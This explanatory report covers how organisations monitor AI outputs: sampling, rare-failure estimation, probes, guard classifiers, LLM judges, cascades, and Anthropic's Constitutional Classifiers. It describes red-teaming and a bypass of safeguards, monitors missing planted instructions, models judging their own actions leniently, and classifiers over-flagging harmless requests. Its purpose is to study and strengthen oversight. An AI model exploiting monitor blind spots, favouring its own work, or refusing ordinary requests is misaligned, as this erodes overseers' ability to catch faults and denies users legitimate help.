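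In production, sampling by risk as well as views made violations 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in the sample in three policy areas. Typical configurations use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each area and can detect week-to-week changes of 5–6.5%. The same sample also provides separate estimates by country, content age or part of the platform.

Dobi and colleagues report that replacing most human labelling with a language model cuts labelling time to about one-fifteenth, and operating costs to less than a tenth, of those of a human-only process, at comparable quality. They put the saving per 1,000 labels at about 95%. Weighted sampling separately reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision. Pinterest still has people check a random subset of the labels, since even a small rate of false positives can badly inflate the estimate of how common a rare violation is. Outsiders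 can examine the method but not the resulting prevalence figures, which Pinterest keeps confidential.

### Estimating very rare failures

Weighted sampling of live outputs still works only if enough faults turn up. For failures that occur once in 100,000 answers, a developer can instead use importance sampling, which means generating test answers under conditions that make failures more common and then weighting the results to correct for the change. If P is the probability of a case under normal conditions and Q is its probability under the altered conditions, each failure counts as P/Q. A failure that the altered conditions make 50 times as likely therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

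In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this to the choice of questions. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They created about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They then tested three small models, taking the majority answer from several attempts at each question.

Failures clustered on particular values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On others, a single value accounted for 86% of failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 81% by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team used this pattern through the cross-entropy method, which starts by sampling questions evenly, then makes the values in questions the model gets wrong more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the team mixed some of the original even sampling back in, which keeps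 any one failure from weighing too heavily in the estimate. With a 10% share of even sampling, no failure can count as more than ten failures.

Most savings were more than twofold. The largest was for Gemini on one problem, where the method needed 156 times fewer test questions than sampling evenly to get an equally narrow interval. That result used majority votes over 16 attempts. The saving fell to 2.75-fold with eight attempts and 1.06-fold with four, because random slips were then mixed with the systematic errors. On another problem, where Gemini failed about 2.6% of the time and its errors were more spread out, the method saved almost nothing.

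Despite the title, most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues could estimate precisely were between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above one in 100,000. Where they found no failures, the method had no examples to learn from, and they could give only an upper bound. They also knew the probability of every possible question, which an organisation does not know for questions from real users.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) keeps the question fixed and alters the model. Its method applies when developers have trained a model to make a particular failure rarer. In the main example, Qwen3-8B must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. After this training, the model typically produces no failures in 2,000 attempts.

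ALE has three steps:

- **Amplify.** A program compares the model's word-by-word probabilities before and after the training, and reverses the change until failures become common.
- **Locate.** It tries several strengths of amplification without labelling the answers, and uses the shift in the model's probabilities to choose one where failures should be frequent but not yet close to their maximum.
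- **Estimate.** Researchers label 1,024 answers at that strength. The failures give the amplified failure rate, and their probabilities show how steeply the logarithm of that rate changes with amplification. The method follows this slope back to the normal model.

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 amplified answers were failures, and the trained model was 5.5 units of amplification away. If the slope were 1.5 per unit (an invented figure), the estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about three in 100,000. A slope of 1.7 would give about one in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate threefold.

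The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts from much larger samples. For failure rates down to about one in 100,000, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counts. The largest errors were for longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high.

They also applied importance sampling to the same 1,024 answers. It did well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the normal one. In one case, none of the normal model's failing programs appeared in the amplified sample, and the importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, at 1.3% of the directly counted rate. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of that rate, so the estimate looked precise. In another case, a single unusual failure carried so much weight that the estimate was 11 times too high. ALE reports the slope-based estimate and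 keeps importance sampling as a cross-check. In both cases the two estimates differed more than tenfold, which would alert an auditor to a problem. But the auditor would need the direct counts, which the method is meant to replace, to find out how many of the normal model's failures were missing from the amplified sample.

A kind of failure that the altered conditions rarely produce may be missing from any sample of practical size, even if every failure has some chance of being selected and the estimate would be right on average over endless repetitions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered. It generates answers in stages and allocates more samples to partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure.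 The evidence for ALE so far comes from one small model writing short pieces of code, and the method requires access to the model's probabilities before and after training.

### When reviewers find faults only where they look

Staff who use past faults to decide where to look next can create a feedback loop. Suppose the invented service gives 5,000 answers a day about tax and 5,000 about tenancy, with ten faults in each. Staff happen to review 400 tax answers and 100 tenancy answers a day, so in a month they find about 24 tax faults and six tenancy faults. A manager who divides the next month's reviews in proportion to faults found will keep the same split indefinitely, although the two subjects are equally risky. A manager who moves even more reviews to the subject with more recorded faults will eventually stop checking tenancy answers.

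Comparing faults per review would correct the mistake, since the rate is 0.2% in both subjects. This works only while staff still review some tenancy answers. Once they stop, they record no tenancy faults, however bad the answers become. A risk score trained on these records would miss the same faults. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because they know the outcome only for cases that someone chose to examine.

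### Lessons from tax audits

Tax authorities have faced this problem for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and targeted audits. Each year the IRS picks about 15,000 returns by stratified random sampling and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk score that helps select returns for targeted audits. It does not use targeted audit results for either purpose, so auditors' past choices do not feed back into the score.

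Working with the IRS, the team used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate alternatives. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns.

| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in estimated average | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
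| Highest predicted, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, weighted towards higher predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Always choosing the highest predictions found the most money, but the resulting estimates clustered tightly around the wrong figure. A small random share removed much of the bias. The method in the last row, which the team developed, corrects each result by its probability of selection. It found over three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and was almost unbiased, but its estimates varied about twice as much. (The small bias for random selection reflects chance in a limited number of simulations.)

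Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulations, 53% of randomly chosen returns needed no significant correction, compared with 37% of those with the highest predictions. Reviewing a sound AI answer takes staff time but usually requires nothing from the user, although it can intrude on their privacy.

The results also depend on what the risk score predicts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues analysed 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They give a range because the IRS does not collect data on race, so they had to infer it from names and neighbourhoods.

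Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were audited more often at every level of underpayment, so differences in how much tax people underpaid did not explain the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to learn what other selection rules would have done, because these audits included people the IRS would not normally have chosen.

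The main IRS programme for auditing these claimants looks for credits that people claimed wrongly. In the simulations, that objective led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. When the researchers selected claimants by total unpaid tax instead, Black claimants had lower audit rates than others. People who left out business income had the largest underpayments and were disproportionately not Black. Errors about which children qualified for credits were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The operators of an AI service can unknowingly make a similar choice by training its risk score to predict complaints. Reviewers will then concentrate on the faults that users notice and report.

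Cost can also influence that choice. The IRS mostly audits the credit by mail, which costs relatively little. Selecting by total unpaid tax would recover more money but require more expensive audits of business income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the number of examiners who conduct in-person audits, which more often involve people with higher incomes, fell by 25–40% between 2010 and 2019.

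## How do automated monitors work, and how accurate are they?

An automated monitor can check every output, including types that staff don't consider risky. The four main kinds of monitor, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are fixed rules, activation probes, trained classifiers and LLM judges. They differ in their inputs, and so in which faults they can detect.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags any output that matches a pattern written in advance. The pattern can be a list of words, a format such as a credit card number, or a limit such as the maximum dose of a drug. Most rules give a yes or no, but a program can also count matches and flag outputs that exceed a set total. Rules take very little computing power to run, and staff can always see why a rule flagged something.

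Word lists miss faults phrased in other words, and many wrong answers contain no suspicious words. Word lists also flag harmless text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. Precision can vary widely between lists. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher rechecked a sample of automated matches by hand and found that 16% were right in one category of words, compared with 89% for apologies.

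Rules are better suited to faults that contradict a record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested ways to catch answers that cite a clause no longer in force. A simple program looked up each clause and flagged exactly those that the record listed as replaced. Seven language models given the same information from the record each wrongly flagged between 2 and 37 of 42 correct answers. However, the lookup depends on the record being accurate, and it can't judge anything the record leaves out.

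### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe turns these numbers into a score. The simplest kind works like this:

score = σ(b + average of w · x)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights, and w · x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The probe averages this sum over all the tokens and adds a constant, b. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

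Probes add little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. But they require access to the model's internals, which an organisation that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which an AI's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes do not check whether the AI's answer is right.

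GPT-4o generated the training data by first creating situations, then writing messages about them in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. The team removed ambiguous examples and those whose wording revealed the label. The probes use the activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

The researchers tested the probes on about 6,500 examples from six existing datasets, which included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and messages about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and the team again dropped the ambiguous cases. Half of the examples in each test set were high-stakes.

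On average, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes example above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models that the team had prompted or trained for the same task performed comparably but used about a million times as much computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best language model detected 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the best probe. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users.

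Single words could cause the probe to make mistakes. For example, it classified a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes had the opposite effect, making the probe less reliable at recognising serious cases. Training the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so all these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, although the researchers found that its labels largely matched their own on the subsets they checked.

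Probes can also beat LLM judges. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared the two at finding wrong answers to reasoning problems. The probe ranked wrong answers ahead of right ones better than the judge did in all six combinations of model and dataset, though the size of its lead depended on the judge's strength.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check users' prompts, rather than the model's answers, for requests for help with cyberattacks. The team tested the probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training data, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as an LLM judge.

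| | Simple averaging probe | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about legitimate security work | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long, ordinary | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attack requests missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
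| Spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack request in very long prompts (up to about a million tokens) because averaging over so much harmless text hid the harmful part. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Another version, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attack requests but flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training took 22 times the resources.

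Overall, the selected probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. The comparison used language models from 2025, and newer ones might be better judges.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a separate model that reads the text of a conversation and gives a score, often one for each type of harm. Developers usually start with a language model and train it on labelled examples, so it learns the policy and doesn't need written instructions each time. Classifiers that check content for safety are often called guard models. They use more computing power than probes because they must process the text from scratch, but usually less than LLM judges.

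*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the AI company Reflection. The model reads a conversation once and gives 14 scores, one for each category of harm. The team trained it on about 60,000 examples labelled by a panel of language models and another 107,000 scored by a larger classifier. On data that people also labelled, the panel agreed with the majority of three annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Some of what the guard model learned was therefore probably wrong by human standards.

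The researchers compared Iris with seven open models, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests. The next best models caught 65.7% and 66.1%, respectively. The other models used 2 to 14 times as much computing power per item.

This was Reflection's own benchmark, based on its policy. The team also tested the models on public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with that policy, and the best general-purpose model scored slightly higher than Iris. Iris's results also varied by subject. For example, it caught 61% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, well below its overall rate. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-positive rates may differ in real use.

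### LLM judges

An LLM judge is given a written policy along with the output and returns a verdict, often after reasoning about the case. Staff can change what it checks for by rewriting the policy, without training a new model. It can also read supporting evidence, such as a patient's records or the steps an AI agent took. But processing this material and generating text make it the most expensive of the four kinds to run.

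It can be hard to set a useful threshold for a judge. In the Iris comparison, scores were based on the probability that each judge assigned to its verdict. The reasoning models' scores clustered near 0 and 1, with few in between. At its default setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris on requests by a measure that combines precision and sensitivity (88.5% against 88.8%). Under the 5% limit, however, it caught only 46.6% of the harmful requests, because raising its threshold enough to remove false flags also removed many correct ones.

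A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it sees. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on the work of AI agents in a simulated system of patient records. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct task records by inserting a single error into each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test.

- **Final answer only.** The judges flagged 56% of the correct records, and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged.
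- **Answer and the agent's actions.** They detected many more errors but still flagged 39–44% of the correct records.
- **Answer, actions and the data the system returned.** They flagged only 7% of the correct records and detected most errors.

Showing the judges the agent's own reasoning did not improve the overall results, and made them worse at noticing misreported values. A model trained for medicine did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Even the 7% false-positive rate would produce about 7,000 false flags a day at the invented service.

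Organisations sometimes use a judge for a long time without comparing its verdicts with people's. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) reports an audit of GPT-4o mini as a judge of database queries written by AI. The audit measured the judge's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge scored 0.42 on 200 randomly chosen queries. On a set chosen to include many queries it had flagged, it scored 0.04 and rejected 77% of the queries that people considered correct.

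In many of these cases, the judge wrongly treated an unfamiliar code in the results as an error. Hiding the results reduced the false flags, but the judge then missed 60% of the bad queries. Replacing the model worked much better. Two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the random set, and Qwen cost about 1/300 as much per check as Opus.

### Thresholds and rare faults

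Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false flags, but the monitor also catches fewer faults. The table gives made-up accuracy figures to show how this might work for one monitor at the invented service.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
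| High | 70% | 0.2% | 70 | 200 | 26% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.02% | 40 | 20 | 67% |

Most flags at the medium setting are false, even though it catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags only 1% of sound answers. There are 99,900 sound answers and only 100 faults, so the monitor raises 999 false flags and 90 true ones, or about 11 false flags for every true one. Staff can review fewer than half of these 1,089 flags in a day.

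The general formula for precision is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When faults are rare, the false-positive rate affects precision much more than sensitivity does. If the monitor caught every fault but still flagged 1% of sound answers, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5%, while still catching 90% of faults, would raise precision to 15.3%.

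This is also why precision on a test set can be misleading. Half of the examples in the test by McKenzie and colleagues were high-stakes. At one setting, their best probe detected 43% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, so about 98% of its flags would be right. With the same error rates at the invented service, it would produce 43 true flags and 999 false ones, so its precision would be 4%. The best language model would reach 5%.

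When staff can't review every flag, a higher threshold can help them find more faults. If they have time for 500 reviews and read a random 500 of the 1,089 flags from the medium setting, they would find about 41 faults. With the high threshold, they could read all 270 flags, find 70 faults and have 230 reviews left. They could also read the 500 highest-scoring flags from the medium setting, which amounts to raising the threshold until only 500 flags remain.

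### Blocking an answer or asking for a review

A false flag does more damage when the monitor blocks flagged answers than when it only sends them to staff for review. If the invented service blocked every answer flagged at the medium setting, it would stop 90 faulty answers a day but also withhold 999 sound ones, some of which people might need urgently. If it only sent flagged answers for review, the false flags would take up reviewers' time and reduce users' privacy, but everyone would get their answer. That includes the 90 people with faulty answers, which a reviewer might not see until later.

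The service could use two thresholds. It could block only the answers above the very high threshold, which would stop 40 faulty answers and 20 sound ones. Staff could then review the other 210 answers above the high threshold, 30 of which would be faulty.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighing false flags against missed attacks. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. The false-positive rate on legitimate security questions, which resemble attacks, got less than half the weight of the missed-attack rate. Because the weights apply to rates and not to individual cases, the tenfold weight does not necessarily favour users over safety. At the invented service, one percentage point of false positives is 999 sound answers, while ten points of missed faults is ten faults. Under the same weights, catching one more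 fault would therefore justify up to about 100 false flags.

### When the monitor makes the same mistakes as the model

A language model that checks another model's answers may have learned from much of the same text. If both have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the checking model will pass the wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

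both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims, so the second model misses 10% of the first one's errors. If ρ is 0.3, both accept 3.7%, and the second model misses 37% of the first one's errors. The second model's sensitivity as a monitor would then be 63% rather than 90%, and testing it on errors from unrelated models might not reveal the difference.

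Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.25 when the models answered in text and 0.28 when probes read their activations. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were no more independent.

Pairing models from different families (series that share a developer and design) did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, that share fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An organisation that picks a less accurate monitor because it comes from another developer may therefore gain nothing. The models in this study judged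 fixed claims, and the researchers suggest that errors may be more correlated when models judge one another's answers.

Other researchers have found similar patterns:

- **More capable models make more similar mistakes.** *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their abilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design.
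- **Cheap and expensive judges can fail together.** Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. When one of the cheaper models, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. Some of this may reflect differences in how the human raters and the models read the rating scales.
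- **Large panels contain few independent votes.** *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

The number of independent votes in a panel of n judges can be estimated as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The denominator has the same form as the design effect for clustered samples. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied this formula to 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 and estimated about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike the panel of nine, this panel outperformed every individual judge.

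A model may also be lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the models had just generated, and small or absent for the work of other models or people. Tests that use stored outputs can therefore miss the effect.

Combining different kinds of monitor can improve accuracy. In Ghafouri's clinical test, LLM judges and a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record together detected 97% of the inserted errors. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model often beat either one alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. But adding a second monitor can also reduce accuracy. When Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o mini with a stronger judge, agreement with people fell. The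 two disagreed on 154 queries, and the stronger judge was right on 142 of them.

### Coverage and drift

A monitor is reliable only for the kinds of fault its developers designed or tested it for. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two widely used guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the benchmark included others. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of cases in which someone had planted instructions in material an AI agent would read. The false-positive rate was about the same in both tests, so it did not reflect this difference.

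A monitor may detect a fault but have no way to report it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the service's automated check passed all 100. The service's LLM judge had often written notes about such problems, but it could score the agent only on understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the service. It filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. These scores did not affect whether a conversation passed, which depended only on technical failures and a few fixed rules.

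Accuracy can also drift after deployment, as users ask about new subjects or the organisation updates the model. Probes need particular care after an update, because the new model's activations may not represent the same things as the old one's. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before acting, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

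The number of flags is a poor guide to drift. Suppose the invented service's monitor, at the medium setting, goes from catching 90% of faults to catching 45%. Daily flags drop from 1,089 to 1,044, a change that could easily be due to chance on any one day. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5% instead, staff get about 500 extra flags a day even though the answers are no worse. To tell what has changed, staff need to review some flagged answers and some unflagged ones.

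A lack of flags can also mean that the monitor is off. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that safety monitoring was not running during some laboratory tests that led to incidents.

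## When should a cheap check pass a case to a stronger model?

An organisation can avoid running an expensive monitor on every output by putting a cheaper one in front of it. In the simplest cascade, the cheap monitor (stage one) scores everything. Outputs below its threshold get no further check, and the rest go to a more accurate monitor (stage two), which decides whether to flag them. The average cost of checking an output is:

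C = C1 + f·C2

A two-stage check costs an average of C1 + f × C2 per output, where C1 and C2 are the costs of running each stage on one output and f is the share of outputs that stage one passes on. If stage one costs 1 unit, stage two costs 30, and 5% of outputs reach stage two, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.5 units, compared with 30 for running stage two on everything. Outputs that reach stage two take longer to check because the stages run one after the other.

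### A two-stage calculation

Suppose stage one at the invented service has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It passes on 95 of the 100 faults and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound answers, or 5,090 answers in all. Stage two flags 90% of the faults it receives and 1% of the sound answers it receives. That leaves about 135 flags, of which about 85 are faults, so precision is 63%. Staff can read every flag and still have time for about 365 more reviews that day.

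The table compares this cascade with the alternatives, using the invented costs above.

| | Answers stage two reads | Faults caught | False flags | Precision | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 0 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Stage two alone | 100,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 30 |
| Cascade | 5,090 | 85 | 50 | 63% | 2.5 |
| Cascade with a looser stage one (99% sensitivity, 20% false positives) | 20,079 | 89 | 200 | 31% | 7.0 |

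The cascade catches slightly fewer faults than either stage alone, but it raises only a twentieth as many false flags as stage two alone. The five faults that stage one misses never reach stage two, so even a perfect stage two could catch only 95. Lowering stage one's threshold sends more faults to stage two. In the last row, this catches about four more faults a day but nearly triples the cost and quadruples the false flags.

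These figures assume that stage two's error rates hold for the answers it receives, which stage one picked because they looked faulty. If developers measured the 90% and 1% on ordinary traffic, the figures also assume that the two stages make independent errors. In the worst case, all 999 sound answers that stage two would wrongly flag are among the 4,995 it receives. Precision is then about 8%, no better than for stage two alone.

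The cascade catches between 85 and 90 faults, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap. It catches 90 if stage two would also have missed the five faults that stage one missed, and 85 if stage two would have caught all five.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for a set of filters before and after it adopted a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and restricted content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

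The team then paid people to look for weaknesses in a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

An improved version, tested automatically, refused over 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming were done on an earlier version, so they provide little evidence about this one. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one method of getting round the safeguards that worked across many questions.

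Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), looked for ways to reduce the computing cost. They tried several cheap first stages on prompts about biological weapons, always with their largest classifier as stage two. Two worked best: a probe, and a copy of the main model with only its final layer retrained. With these, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the largest classifier on everything, without a significant loss of accuracy. (The team used illustrative costs, because the real ones are confidential.)

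In some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the largest classifier alone, even though a weaker model chose which prompts reached that classifier. The researchers think this is because the two models made different errors. With a low threshold, stage one removes many harmless prompts that stage two would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones that it would have caught. At the invented service, stage one removes 949 of stage two's 999 false flags, but only four or five of its 90 true ones.

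The researchers measured this advantage on a fixed set of test prompts and caution that it may not hold against adversaries. If someone finds harmful prompts that the weak model confidently classifies as harmless, those prompts never reach the strong model. Some of the test prompts came from red-teamers, but they had been attacking other classifiers.

The second generation did go through red-teaming of its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs:

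| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Live traffic refused | High-risk weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

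In the third design, stage one costs about a third as much as stage two and passes on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of stage two alone, with 77% of it in stage one, which matches the share the team reports. Any large further saving therefore had to come from a cheaper stage one. (The cascade was not the only reason this design cost less than the second. A more efficient model in stage two reduced the cost threefold by itself.)

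In the final design, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about 110 times as much traffic as the full system does. The probe can use a low threshold because a false flag only leads to another check.

Anthropic puts the new system's computing overhead at about 1%, down from 23.7%, and reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the 2025 figure for the first generation. In the table, where the same team measured both designs, refusals fell by about a third.

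The final design went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight test questions. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the questions. However, that rate is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design is probably more robust, but these counts can't establish by how much.

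When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Anthropic now sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers are designed to flag many probably harmless requests, to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous one. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?", as described in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. At launch, Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions involved no switch, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

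Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

### Suspicious cases or uncertain ones

Anthropic's cascades send outputs that look suspicious to stage two. Another rule is to send the outputs that stage one can't classify confidently. This rule needs two thresholds. Stage one clears outputs that score below the lower threshold, directly flags those that score above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to stage two.

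When faults are rare, the two rules send almost the same cases to stage two. Suppose stage one at the invented service is very confident about 60 of the 5,090 answers it would otherwise pass on, and 40 of the 60 are faults. The second rule flags those 60 directly, so stage two receives 5,030 answers and does about 1% less work. The service then catches about four faults that stage two would have missed, but it also flags 20 sound answers that stage two would probably have cleared. If a flag blocks the answer, the second check is probably worth the small amount of extra work.

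McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations. They tried sending a language model the examples with the highest probe scores, the lowest scores, or the scores nearest the median. Sending those nearest the median worked most consistently when they averaged the probe's score with the language model's. For one language model, sending the 40% of examples nearest the median worked as well as sending all of them.

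Even so, the researchers would not recommend this rule for a deployed system, which would identify high-stakes conversations in order to send them for further checks. Half of their test data was also high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the probe was least certain. At the invented service, almost all the answers nearest the median would be ordinary and sound.

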